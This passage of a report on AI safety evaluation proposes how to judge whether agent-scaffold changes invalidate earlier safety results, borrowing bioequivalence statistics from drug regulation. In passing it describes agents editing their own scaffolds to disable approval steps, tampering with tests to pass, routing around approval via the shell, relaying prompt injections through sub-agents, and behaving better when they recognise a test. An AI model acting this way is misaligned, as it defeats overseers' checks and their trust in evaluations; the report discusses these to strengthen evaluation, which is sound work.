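| A different complete scaffold | Up to 42 points in attack success | Good: four recent models, repeated runs, cause unknown (Bai and colleagues) |
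| Skills that make tools usable | More work done and more unsafe actions | Fair: six models from 2026, but only 24 risky tasks (Li, Choe and colleagues) |
| Tools for a model that had none | Many chat refusals fail to carry over | Direction fair, size weak: old or small open models (Gupta and colleagues; Yu and colleagues) |
| Fresh sessions instead of long ones | Less safe at the start | Fair for seven open models, untested on commercial ones (Sun and colleagues) |
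| Web retrieval | More harmful answers | Fair for small open models, with a much smaller effect on most commercial ones (Nawal and colleagues) |
| Format of tool descriptions | Fewer refusals with JSON | Weak beyond models of about 8 billion parameters (Pan and colleagues) |

The last four effects may shrink as models improve. In the experiments on web pages and session length, the scores of the models that were initially safest generally changed least. But a score near 100% has little room to change, and even a small change in a rare behaviour can matter in a product that handles millions of requests. The scaffold also still matters for stronger models, since the attacks in HarnessRisk often succeeded against some of the strongest models of early 2026.

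## Recording the tested configuration and sorting a proposed change

Users complained that the models in Claude Code had become worse after Anthropic made three changes to the product in March and April 2026. The models themselves had not changed. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that Anthropic had lowered the default effort setting, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation. Anthropic's own evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems either.

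Anthropic could search the full history of its scaffold, but an evaluator deciding whether a safety result still applies often has much less information. Before any new testing, the evaluator should therefore record the reference configuration and work out how the proposed change could affect each result.

### What the record should contain

Several research groups have published templates for describing a scaffold. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, use eight components, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, use seven layers. Both cover much the same ground as the six parts in Guo and colleagues' survey. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, add the scoring, because two versions of a scoring program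 can disagree about the same answer. A record meant for safety decisions should combine these lists and add the safeguards and the decision threshold:

| Part | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact dated version for each role, the reasoning and sampling settings, and the date of the run |
| Prompts | The full text of every prompt, including those for planners, critics and sub-agents |
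| Tools | Every tool switched on, with its version, its description word for word and the form of its error messages |
| Permissions and access | Which actions the scaffold allows, holds for approval or blocks, and which accounts, files and networks the agent can reach |
| Orchestration | How the loop runs, which call delegates to which, what each call sees, and when the system retries or stops |
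| Context handling | The size limit, how the scaffold shortens a long history, and what it keeps between sessions |
| Budgets | Limits on tokens, turns, time, attempts and parallel agents |
| Safeguards | Each filter, monitor and approval step, with its version and a note of what passes through it |
| Scoring | The task list, the scorer's version, how it counts crashed runs, and the result at which the decision would change |

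The entries need to be detailed. Zhang and colleagues compared three scaffolds and used 25 entries to describe each, including how many earlier states the scaffold kept in case it had to go back. Permissions and access limits need separate descriptions because, as Gertler and colleagues point out, they fail independently. An agent confined to one folder can still delete everything in it, and an approval step cannot stop a program that has escaped its confinement.

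The record should describe the settings actually used. Starace had planned to turn on reasoning for every model but left it off because of the cost, so the published plan doesn't match the tested configuration. When rerunning failed cases, Starace also began cutting the oldest tool results from histories that reached 200,000 tokens, so only the reruns used this slightly different scaffold.

It also matters which of a company's configurations the record describes. Gertler and colleagues cite preliminary experiments at OpenAI in which the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall more than 100-fold under a production scaffold and prompt.

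A company can keep its prompts private and still make the record useful by publishing a hash of each file, a short code computed from the contents that changes if the contents do. An authorised checker can then confirm that the company's private copy is the version that was tested. The company can also mark the entries that its safety decision depends on, as drug makers do with established conditions.

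### How much published evaluations disclose

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. They could not decide which to cite. The reports had used different scaffolds, and someone had since moved the version label on one of them.

They then scored the papers that introduced eight well-known agent benchmarks, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. The average across all topics was 0.38. Seven papers scored 0.5 for disclosure of the scaffold, and one scored 0. None identified its software environment precisely. Some named a Docker image (a packaged copy of the environment) by a tag, but the image's owner can later move the tag to a different image. None reported what the runs cost. This was a pilot with a single auditor, who could reasonably have scored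 a few entries differently.

Larger surveys of academic papers find that most also omit more basic facts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that 18.4% of the full-text papers it examined gave the evaluation date, and that 21.2% of papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) found the exact model version in 16.43% of 286 papers.

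These are academic papers, and companies may keep much better records of the evaluations behind their release decisions, but outsiders mostly can't tell. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team, complains that most model evaluation results are shared without the scaffold. Without the scaffold, nobody outside the company can judge whether a later change matters.

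### Changes nobody announces

A company's system can change even if its own scaffold stays the same, because other organisations control some of the parts. Model providers sometimes assign an existing model name to a new version without announcing it. Starace fixed the models to particular versions where possible, but Google's preview model had no more specific name. Two of Starace's scaffolds also used the model provider's own search tool where one was available. A provider can change how such a tool ranks or filters pages without changing any files on the evaluator's computer.

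Websites also change, and the CORE-Bench team notes that some agent tasks become harder as more sites add CAPTCHAs. A change may also be hostile. In a "rug pull" attack, someone alters a tool that a company has already vetted and still trusts.

Some agents can edit their own scaffolds. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that changes a test to accept incomplete work, then gives a new tool permission to write files, then switches off the approval step for that tool. Each edit may not look alarming on its own. Gertler and colleagues recommend recording the old and new values for each change, who or what requested it, and who authorised it, in a log that the agent cannot write to.

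At the start of each run, software can compare hashes of the prompts, tool descriptions and permissions with those in the reference record. Parts hosted on someone else's servers need a different check, such as running the same small set of tasks every week and looking for a shift in the results. This check will still miss some changes. Anthropic's reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and it got past code reviews, automated tests and the company's own use of the product, so the weekly set should include some long and interrupted sessions.

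### Four questions to ask of a change

**Does it permit an action the tested system could not take?** The answer should depend on what the agent can reach, whatever its instructions allow. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, makes this distinction by counting the actions an agent could plausibly reach through its tools, passwords and network connections if a control failed. If an agent is only supposed to read a database but its password also permits deletion, the answer is yes. Fetching information also counts as an action, because a browser can supply answers the model could not have worked out.

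**Does it alter what the model sees when it makes a safety-relevant choice?** Such choices include whether to refuse, ask for permission, disclose something or run a command. The answer is yes for any edit to the system prompt, because the model reads that prompt before every choice. It is also yes for changes to tool descriptions, to how the scaffold shortens a history, or to what one agent passes to another. Burugupalli and colleagues give an example in which agents choose hospitals for a clinical trial. One agent correctly extracts the trial's requirements and another correctly retrieves past enrolment, but the hand-off leaves out each hospital's current capacity, so the final ranking is misleading. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this fault.

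**Does it add effort?** More tokens, time, retries and parallel agents all count, and so does a scaffold that fits more steps into the same token limit. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, a finding that the model failed a task at high effort would still have applied. But when Anthropic raised the default for Opus 4.7 in April to "xhigh", the setting above high, results from lower settings became weaker evidence about the model as most users ran it.

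**Does it touch a safeguard?** A change can alter a filter or an approval step, or open a route around one. A missing capability, such as an agent's lack of internet access, can also be a safeguard, even if nobody listed it as one. If nobody can answer one of the four questions, the company should treat the answer as yes.

### Three levels of evidence

The levels below are this report's proposal, and no regulator or standards body has adopted them. Burugupalli and colleagues compared the main standards and rules that apply to AI in drug development and found that none specified minimum requirements for controlling changes to orchestration.

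The closest published scheme is in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026). They propose that each agent in a bank should have a profile stating what it may do and under what controls. Some changes would void the profile, others would require partial retesting, and the rest would have no effect. Changes that would void it include adding a more consequential kind of action, removing a critical control and creating new paths for agents to delegate work. They also include any change to the model or scaffold "that can alter tested behavior", which could include almost any prompt edit.

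*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) is stricter. It proposes that an outside body certify how autonomously an agent works, and that the developer repeat the whole procedure whenever the agent's specifications or environment change. Scaffolds may change too quickly for that. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 in ten days in April 2026. Requiring full recertification for each version would probably lead companies to stop reporting or making changes, including security fixes.

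The alternative proposed here assigns a level to each evaluation result separately, because the same change can leave one result intact and undermine another:

- **Log only:** the company records the change and its reasons, and the old result stands.
- **Bridging test:** the company runs a smaller study to check that the old result carries over.
- **Repeat:** the company runs the evaluation again on the changed system, with tasks that use whatever is new.

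If the answer to all four questions is no, the company only logs the change. If any answer is yes, the company runs at least a bridging test of every result the change could affect. It repeats the evaluation if the old one could not have tested what is new, such as a different kind of action, several times the effort or a safeguard that works differently.

This table applies the rule to eleven common changes, assuming that each result has plenty of headroom:

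| Change | Questions answered yes | "Could not do it" finding | Behavioural rate | Safeguard result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a log format the model never reads | None | Log only | Log only | Log only, unless a monitor reads the log |
| Remove a tool | What it sees | Log only | Bridging test | Bridging test |
| Reword the system prompt or a tool description, keeping the safety rules | What it sees | Bridging test | Bridging test | Log only, if code enforces the safeguard |
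| Add instructions that make existing tools usable | New actions, what it sees | Repeat | Repeat | Bridging test |
| Add web browsing | New actions, what it sees, safeguards | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Add a tool that can send, pay or delete | New actions, what it sees, safeguards | Bridging test | Repeat | Repeat |
| Change the rule for when the agent asks permission | What it sees, safeguards | Log only | Repeat | Repeat |
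| Keep the model's reasoning between steps | What it sees | Repeat | Bridging test | Log only |
| Raise the token limit tenfold | Effort | Repeat | Bridging test | Bridging test |
| Add a critic that reviews each draft | What it sees, effort | Bridging test | Bridging test | Log only |
| Split work among parallel sub-agents | What it sees, effort | Repeat | Repeat | Bridging test |

Some of these entries have better support than others. Experiments on current models have shown large capability gains from bigger token budgets and from keeping a model's reasoning, but the entries for removing a tool rest more on argument than on measurement. Findings that a model did something dangerous are not in the table because they almost always need only a log entry.

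Adding instructions counts as permitting new actions even when the permissions stay the same. In Li and colleagues' office simulation, agents without instructions had access to email and documents but could hardly use it, and they produced over a thousand errors by inventing commands.

Changing the rule about asking permission affects the two kinds of safety result more than capability results. Capability tests usually let the model act freely, so a new approval rule would not change their findings. If an evaluator ran them with the approval step on, that step may have caused some failures, and the tests would need repeating if the rule were loosened.

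### Headroom

Headroom, the gap between the measured misbehaviour rate and the rate that would change a safety decision, matters here as therapeutic range does for drugs. If that decision would change at a rate of 5%, an agent measured at 0.1% can tolerate a prompt change that an agent measured at 4% cannot.

SUPAC-IR has no Level 2 for changed amounts in narrow-range drugs, and a similar rule would work for scaffolds. If a result is close to the threshold, any change that would otherwise need a bridging test needs the evaluation repeated instead, because a small study can't distinguish a harmless shift from one that crosses the threshold.

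Whether a result has little headroom depends on how much such a change can shift it. More forceful wording in a critic's prompt lowered the score of one of Gringras's models by 22 percentage points, so a safety rate 3 points from its limit has little headroom against a prompt edit. The evaluator should also allow for chance in the original result. A model that failed all 40 attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of about 7%, so against a threshold of 10% the headroom may be only 3 points.

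Large headroom sometimes justifies a lighter test. If a company raises a token limit and already has results at several lower limits, it can estimate how much further the score is likely to rise, and a bridging test may be enough to check that estimate. OpenAI reasoned similarly about the "pro" version of GPT-5. This reasoning works less well when a change lets the model take a new kind of action, because the company has no earlier results to base an estimate on.

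### Removing a tool

An agent that failed a task with its full set of tools will usually still fail with fewer. But a model with too many tools may choose badly among them, so removing some can improve its performance. Zhang and colleagues cite a case at the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. If the old scaffold offered a long and confusing list of tools, a "could not" finding is worth a bridging test even after a removal.

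Behaviour is less predictable. Suppose an agent has a tool for asking a human colleague, and the company removes it because it slows the work down. When the agent meets an unclear instruction, it now has to guess or give up. Its rate of unsafe actions could rise even though it can do less than before.

Removing a tool can also weaken a safeguard by shifting work to another tool. An agent that loses its file-editing tool may edit files through the shell, as Claude Opus 5 presumably did in Liu and Han's test. If a company had put its approval step on the editing tool, edits made through the shell might bypass that step. A bridging test should therefore check how the agent now does the removed tool's work.

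### Several changes at once

When a release contains several changes, each evaluation result takes the strictest level that any of those changes requires. A harmless change to a log format does not offset the risk of a new payment tool, so the levels should not be averaged. Hsu and colleagues similarly rate the evidence for an agent on four aspects and let the weakest determine the overall rating.

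The strictest level is a minimum, because changes can interact. Anthropic says its request for shorter answers hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". The company should therefore ask the four questions again about the whole package, and in particular whether one new part's output becomes another's input. If so, it should test the parts together and consider a stricter level. Testing each change separately could miss a harmful combination, as it would have with Eprex.

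### An invented example: a coding agent

Suppose a company has evaluated a coding agent that works alone, without internet access, on up to 2 million tokens. The company now wants to give it web access, reword its system prompt and let it divide work among five parallel sub-agents, each with its own 2 million tokens. The decision to release the agent rested on four results:

- **Intrusion:** the agent solved 1 of 40 tasks that involved breaking into a network. The company would add stronger protections at 8.
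- **Finding flaws:** it found 31 of 50 known security flaws in source code. This was above the company's limit, so only vetted customers can use the agent for that work.
- **Cheating:** it tampered with software tests to make its code pass in 6 of 300 runs, or 2%. The limit is 5%.
- **Deletion check:** code in the scaffold stopped all 200 attempts to delete files outside the project without approval. The limit is a failure rate of 5%.

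The levels come out as follows:

| Result | Web access | New prompt | Sub-agents | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Repeat | Bridging test | Repeat | Repeat |
| Finding flaws | Log only | Log only | Log only | Log only |
| Cheating | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Deletion check | Bridging test | Log only | Bridging test | Bridging test |

The intrusion test needs to be repeated because the agent can now look up attack methods and because the five sub-agents together can use 10 million tokens, five times the tested limit. Some of AISI's cyber tasks were solvable only with at least that many.

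The result on finding flaws stands because the company has already restricted that use. A better scaffold might raise the score but would not change the decision. The company would need new evidence to lift the restriction later.

The new prompt alone would normally call for a bridging test of cheating, but this result is too close to the limit, so the evaluation should be repeated. The agent cheated in 6 of 300 runs, and the 95% confidence interval extends to about 4.3%, less than 1 point below the limit. Web access also lets the agent cheat in a new way, by copying a published solution, so the repeated evaluation should include tasks whose answers are online.

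The deletion check needs less work because it runs in code outside the model, where a reworded prompt can't switch it off. But web access lets the agent download and run other people's scripts, which may delete files in ways the check hasn't been tested on. The sub-agents' commands go through the same check, which now has to handle five of them at once. A bridging test can cover both the downloaded scripts and the simultaneous commands.

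The company also has to check whether the changes interact. A sub-agent might read a web page that contains a hidden instruction and pass that instruction to the main agent in its report. The main agent may be more likely to follow the instruction there than if it had read the page itself. The tested agent never read a web page, so none of the four results covers this risk, and the company needs a new evaluation of prompt injection.

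Changing the design may take less work than testing it. If the company limited web access to a short list of programming manuals and made the sub-agents share the original budget of 2 million tokens, a bridging test might be enough for the intrusion result.

### Why the size of an edit is a poor guide

One objection is that prompts have no scale like SUPAC-IR's percentages, so the levels are only opinions. Zhang and colleagues list a principled measure of the distance between two scaffolds as an open problem.

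The first half of this objection is right. Anthropic's two-sentence request for shorter answers limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. It passed several weeks of internal testing. But when Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Large edits can have very little effect. For example, Claude Opus 5 scored about the same in a year-old release of Claude Code as in a current one.

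The levels therefore have to depend on what a change does. Aviation has a rule of this kind. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), the standard DO-330 governs the software tools that companies use when certifying aircraft. If a change to a tool affects how its output supports the certification, the company must qualify the tool again, however small the change looks. Otherwise, the old qualification stands.

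*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar test, which compares what an agent has the authority to do before and after a change, regardless of the change's size. This closely resembles the question about new actions. But comparing permissions alone would have missed the prompt lines that led Grok to praise Hitler, since they gave it no new powers, so the question about what the model sees has to be separate.

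People who judge a change by its function may be mistaken or may want to avoid a test. Few engineers would have guessed that describing tools in JSON could weaken a small model's refusals. Fixed rules leave less room for error, which is why every edit to the system prompt counts as a yes. Anthropic has adopted a similar rule for Claude Code and now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. These evaluations are mainly meant to catch drops in quality, so a company that copied the practice would need to add safety tests.

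For some parts of a scaffold, a company can also run a small test to measure the effect of a change before choosing a level. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) covers agents with hundreds of tools, where a search step produces a shortlist and the model chooses from it. The paper suggests running the search on a fixed set of requests before and after the collection of tools changes. The company then measures how much the shortlists differ and how often a suitable tool has dropped out, and repeats the full evaluation only if the difference exceeds a threshold. Like a dissolution test for tablets, this measures an early step that the final result depends on. It would not detect a change in how the model chooses from the same shortlist.

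## Testing whether the changed system is equivalent

A bridging test has to show that a changed system is close enough to the one the company evaluated. Finding no difference between them isn't sufficient, because a small or careless test will rarely find one. Drug regulators therefore require manufacturers to prove similarity within limits set before the test. Both the dissolution test and the study in volunteers work this way.

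### The dissolution test

The company tests at least 12 tablets of each version and combines the differences between their dissolution profiles into a similarity factor called f2. The FDA's SUPAC-IR guidance gives a formula equivalent to this one:

f2 = 50 × log₁₀(100 / √(1 + D))

D is the average of the squared differences between the two versions, in percentage points. Here is an invented example:

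| Time | Old tablet dissolved | New tablet dissolved | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 40% | 34% | 6 | 36 |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 58% | 7 | 49 |
| 45 minutes | 82% | 77% | 5 | 25 |
| 60 minutes | 91% | 89% | 2 | 4 |

The squares add to 114, so D is 28.5 and f2 is about 63. Identical profiles score 100, and the pass mark is 50. A difference of 10 points at every reading gives a score of almost exactly 50, according to *Alternative Analysis Approaches for the Assessment of Pilot Bioavailability/Bioequivalence Studies*. Because the differences are squared, one 20-point gap among four readings lowers the score as much as four 10-point gaps.

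ICH's *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2026), known as M13B, contains the newest rules for calculating f2 and covers tablets sold in several strengths. If individual tablets vary a lot, the company must resample its data many times and show that the lower end of the resulting 90% interval for f2 is at least 46, in addition to reaching a score of 50. If both versions release 85% of the drug within 15 minutes, they count as similar without the calculation.

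M13B also prevents a company from padding the comparison, because normally only the first reading after dissolution levels off counts. If two tablets differ by 12 points at each of four readings, their f2 is 46, which fails. Adding four late readings at which both tablets had fully dissolved would raise it to 53, which passes. An AI company could similarly pad a safety test with harmless requests that every scaffold handles safely. The bridging test should therefore consist mostly of tasks on which the two systems could plausibly differ.

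### The study in volunteers

ICH's *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms M13A* (2024) sets the current standard for the human study, and the FDA began applying it in October 2024. At least 12 volunteers take both versions of the drug in random order (a crossover design). The doses are at least five half-lives apart, so at most about 3% of the first dose remains when the second is taken. A half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of the drug. Comparing each volunteer's results on the two versions largely cancels out differences between people.

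Researchers measure the peak level of the drug in the blood and the total exposure over time. For each measure, they calculate the average ratio of the new version to the old across the volunteers, with a 90% confidence interval. The whole interval must lie between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetrical for ratios because 1/0.8 = 1.25.

A new tablet with a ratio of 92% and an interval of 86% to 98% passes, even though the interval excludes 100%, which indicates a real difference. A tablet with a ratio of 98% and an interval of 78% to 123% fails, although its estimated ratio is closer to 100%. It fails because the company must prove equivalence and its study was too imprecise to do so, not because the study showed that the tablets differ.

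M13A also favours testing under the conditions most likely to reveal a difference. Volunteers usually fast beforehand, because food tends to make differences between tablets harder to detect. If patients can take a tablet that melts in the mouth with or without water, the volunteers take it without. For some complex products, a result in fasting volunteers doesn't predict the result after a meal, so the company must test both. An evaluator checking a new memory feature should likewise use long sessions, where a fault is most likely to show.

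### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose an agent acts unsafely in 5 of 100 runs before a scaffold change and in 9 of 100 after it. The usual significance test gives a p-value of about 0.27, above the customary threshold of 0.05, so the difference is not statistically significant. This does not show that the change was harmless.

The observed increase is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.6 points. The 90% confidence interval is 4 ± 1.645 × 3.6, or roughly −2 to +10 points. The data are therefore compatible with both a slight improvement and a tripled unsafe rate.

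A smaller test makes this mistake easier to make. With 20 runs of each system, even an increase from 1 unsafe run to 4 would not be significant. If "no significant difference" were the standard, a company could pass almost any change by testing less.

### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test presumes that the systems differ meaningfully unless there is enough evidence otherwise. The evaluator first sets an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would still be negligible. The evaluator then runs two tests, one to rule out an increase as large as the margin and one to rule out a decrease that large. The systems count as equivalent only if both tests succeed. With the usual 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie within the margin, as the bioequivalence rule does.

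The 2-point limit that Gringras set for scaffold effects was a margin of this kind. The ReAct loop lowered scores by 0.8 points. This drop was statistically significant (p = 0.017 after correction for multiple comparisons), but the results were also equivalent within that margin, so the drop was probably real but too small to matter. That conclusion depended on pooling thousands of responses. Gringras calculated that with 500 cases per group, a drop from 90% would have to be at least about 5.8 points for a single comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

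For a harmful behaviour, the company mainly needs to rule out an increase, so it can test for that alone. The changed agent passes if the upper end of the 90% interval is below the margin. In the example above, the upper end is 10 points, so the agent would fail with any smaller margin.

The evaluator should still investigate a large decrease in unsafe actions. If the rate falls from 9% to 1%, the new scaffold may have made the agent more careful, or it may have broken the email tool.

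### How many runs it takes

If both systems have the same true unsafe rate p, the number of runs needed for each system is approximately:

n = k × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

For an 80% chance of passing, k is 8.56 if the test must rule out changes in both directions and 6.18 if it only has to rule out an increase. With an unsafe rate of 5% and a margin of 2 points, the two-sided test needs 8.56 × 0.095 / 0.0004, or about 2,000 runs of each system. Some other combinations, rounded:

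| Unsafe rate | Margin, in points | Runs of each system, both directions | Runs of each system, increases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 8,100 | 5,900 |
| 5% | 2 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 5% | 5 | 330 | 230 |
| 20% | 2 | 6,900 | 4,900 |
| 20% | 5 | 1,100 | 790 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed. These figures also assume that the change made no difference. If the new scaffold raises the unsafe rate from 5% to 6%, the increase is within a 2-point margin, but the company would need about 6,400 runs of each system for an 80% chance of showing that. Most scaffold experiments in this field are far smaller.

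If an agent does nothing unsafe in 300 independent runs, its true rate of unsafe runs could still be about 1%, since an agent with that rate would have a clean record 5% of the time. The evaluator can estimate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of clean runs, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. In a product that handles a million tasks a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 unsafe runs daily. For harms too rare for this testing to rule out, the company has to rely on safeguards and on monitoring after release.

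### Setting the margin from headroom

Most drugs share the limits of 80% and 125%, although M13A leaves drugs with a narrow therapeutic range to a later guideline. AI safety evaluations have no standard margin, and a fixed one would not make sense. A rise of 2 percentage points is trivial on a sycophancy test that the model already fails 60% of the time. But if an agent leaks passwords in 0.1% of runs, a rise of 2 points makes leaks 21 times as common.

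The evaluator should therefore base the margin on the decision. Subtracting the upper end of the old result's confidence interval from the rate that would change the decision gives the largest increase the company can tolerate.

The hypothetical coding agent cheated in 2% of runs, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.7 percentage points below the 5% limit. To rule out an increase of 0.7 points, the company would need about 4,900 runs of each system.

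Comparing the new system directly with the limit would take far fewer runs than comparing it with the old system. If the company runs the new agent 300 times and sees no more than 8 cases of tampering, it can rule out a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. An agent with a true rate of 2% would pass this test about 85% of the time. This is the statistical reason for repeating an evaluation that left little headroom below the limit.

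A direct test usually needs fewer runs than a comparison of the two systems, even when headroom is large. But a company may still need the comparison, because a short test often has no meaningful limit of its own. The 5% limit applied to a mix of 300 tasks, and a selection of 60 might be much harder or easier. The company can't tell what a 7% rate on those 60 tasks means unless it runs the old system on them too. A comparison on a smaller test may also be the only practical way to extend evidence that is expensive to repeat, such as weeks of attacks by outside experts, to the changed system.

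Running the old system again also catches changes unrelated to the scaffold. If both versions score below the old system's original result, the model provider may have updated the model, or someone may have changed the scorer. The company therefore needs to keep a working copy of the old scaffold. Drug companies similarly test the old product alongside the new one instead of relying on blood levels measured years earlier.

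### Using the same tasks for both systems

Some tasks are much harder than others, just as some volunteers absorb more of a drug. If both systems attempt the same tasks, much of this variation cancels out. The number of tasks then depends on how often the two systems get different outcomes on the same task. With d as the share of tasks where this happens, the formula becomes:

n = k × d / margin²

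In Liu and Han's coding experiments, changing the scaffold changed the outcome on a median of 13% of the hardest tasks. Suppose two systems each solve about half of their tasks and the equivalence margin is 5 percentage points. If the systems are run on separate sets of tasks, a two-sided test would need about 1,700 runs of each. If they are run on the same tasks and disagree on 13% of them, about 450 tasks are enough.

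Pairing saves less for rare behaviour that could happen on any task. If an agent acts unsafely at random in 5% of runs, the two systems' unsafe runs will seldom fall on the same task, so pairing saves nothing. Pairing helps more if the same few tasks cause most of the unsafe runs. Suppose that in every 100 tasks, both systems act unsafely on the same 3, and each does so alone on another 2. Then d is 4%, and the two-sided test with a 2-point margin needs about 860 tasks instead of 2,000.

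Repeating each task is useful, but running 100 tasks 20 times is less informative than running 2,000 different tasks once. If the new scaffold causes trouble only with calendar invitations and only one of the 100 tasks involves an invitation, repeating that task won't show how the scaffold handles other invitations. When estimating uncertainty, Starace grouped the three attempts at each GAIA question so that they didn't count as three separate questions. The estimate also used the same resampled questions for all three scaffolds, which preserved the benefit of pairing.

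Unlike a volunteer in a drug trial, a model doesn't need weeks to clear the first treatment. But if the scaffold stores memories between sessions, the evaluator has to reset them before each run. Otherwise, the second system may read notes on the task that the first one saved.

### Repeating a "could not" finding

An equivalence test is the wrong way to recheck a finding that a model could not do something dangerous. Suppose the model solved 1 of 40 intrusion tasks in the old scaffold and gets the same score on the same test in the new one. The old result was reassuring only because the evaluators had worked hard to help the model succeed. If their prompts and settings work poorly in the new scaffold, the second score is weak evidence of what the model can do there.

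Gringras found an extreme case while trying out the Recursive Language Model framework, which lets a model call itself on parts of a long input. When GPT-5.2 received a benchmark's restrictive system prompt through this framework, the prompt suppressed the framework's functions in all 10 cases tried. Simply rerunning the benchmark would have produced a score for the new scaffold while testing little of what was new in it.

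The company therefore has to elicit the capability again in the new scaffold:

1. Check that the new scaffold works by giving it tasks that the model is known to be able to solve. If it fails these, the problem is probably in the setup.
2. Adjust the prompts, tools and token limits on practice tasks, putting in at least as much effort as the original evaluators did.
3. Run the real test on tasks that nobody used for tuning.
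4. Read the failed runs, and fix any that ended because of a timeout, a malformed tool call or a needless refusal.
5. Compare the best result from either scaffold with the limit.

The last step uses the best result because a model has a dangerous capability even if only one scaffold brings it out. Suppose the coding agent solves 3 of 40 intrusion tasks after tuning, and the limit is 8. With 95% confidence, its true success rate on such tasks is below about 18%, just under the limit of 20% (8 of 40). The decision could stand, but with a much smaller margin than before.

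Elicitation is skilled work, so this step can cost more than the runs. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon paper and less on the others. A company could not do that for every weekly release, but it could tune scaffolds this way when a release adds browsing or multiplies the token budget, and use cheaper checks for releases that clearly add no capability.

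### How a test can give a false result

A larger sample reduces random error, but it can't correct a fault that affects every run.

A new scaffold may change the form of a model's answers without changing their meaning, which can cause scoring errors. While testing commercial frameworks, Gringras found an apparent 48-point gap in factual recall caused by an error in the code that extracted answers. In another case, a missing formatting step made a model seem never to admit uncertainty. Gringras caught both problems by reading the raw answers next to their scores, which takes little time and should be part of every bridging test.

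AI judges are also slightly inconsistent. When Gringras had the same judge score 10,870 responses again, it changed 1.7% of its labels, which is almost as large as the study's 2-point margin. Random disagreement mostly cancels out between two systems, but a judge that reacts to one scaffold's writing style could create or hide a difference of that size. The judge should therefore not see which scaffold produced an answer, so Gringras removed traces of the scaffold before scoring.

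A faulty tool can make an agent look less capable or safer than it is, and it can make the difference between two scaffolds look smaller or larger. The software error in Starace's study shrank the gap between Claude Opus's best and worst scaffolds on the harder questions but widened it from 3 points to 13 on the easier ones.

The evaluator should decide how to treat crashed runs before seeing the scores. ICH has a strict version of this rule for drug studies, under which a company can't drop a volunteer's data just because the data look extreme. It may exclude someone with almost none of the drug in the blood, who probably never swallowed the tablet, but only in exceptional cases, and generally no more than one person per study. A run in which the tools never connected is like that volunteer's data. If there are dozens of such runs, the AI company should repair the setup and test again.

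A change can also fail to take effect. If a script is supposed to replace a line in the system prompt but doesn't find the exact text, both systems will run with the old prompt and appear equivalent. The evaluator should check the prompt that the model actually received.

In Gringras's tests, map-reduce made one model much more sycophantic and another much less so, while the average across models hardly changed. A company that uses several models needs a separate result for each model and for each kind of harm. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the combined score could be almost useless or quite reliable.

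A changed system is less likely to pass overall if it must pass a separate test for each harm. ICH doesn't require a stricter significance level when a company must show that every one of several new products is equivalent, because the extra tests don't make a bad product more likely to pass. However, each extra test is another chance for a good product to fail by bad luck. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has only a 41% chance of passing them all. Raising the overall chance back to 80% would take about 70% more runs in each one-sided test.

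A scaffold may lower a safety score because it makes the model worse at answering questions in general. To check for this, Gringras also gave every model 500 factual questions with no safety content. If a new scaffold lowers both kinds of score, the cause may be an ordinary quality problem, but the company still has to decide whether the less competent system is safe.

**Recognising the test.** A model may notice that it is in a test and behave better than it would in real use. If it notices more often in one scaffold than in the other, the comparison can hide a serious change. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test:

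| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the test | 10% of runs | 60% of runs |
| Acts unsafely when it doesn't | 5% | 11% |
| Measured unsafe rate | 4.5% | 4.4% |

The two systems look equivalent, but in real use the new one would act unsafely more than twice as often. The evaluator can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and compare how often they appear in each scaffold. This will miss cases in which the model notices the test but doesn't mention it. Building the test tasks from real use of the product also helps, so that neither scaffold makes them stand out.

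### The missing intermediate measure

The comparison with drugs is weakest here. Measuring a drug's level in the blood can replace a clinical trial because that level accounts for nearly all of a tablet's effect. The dissolution test is a further shortcut that predicts the blood level from how the tablet dissolves in a beaker.

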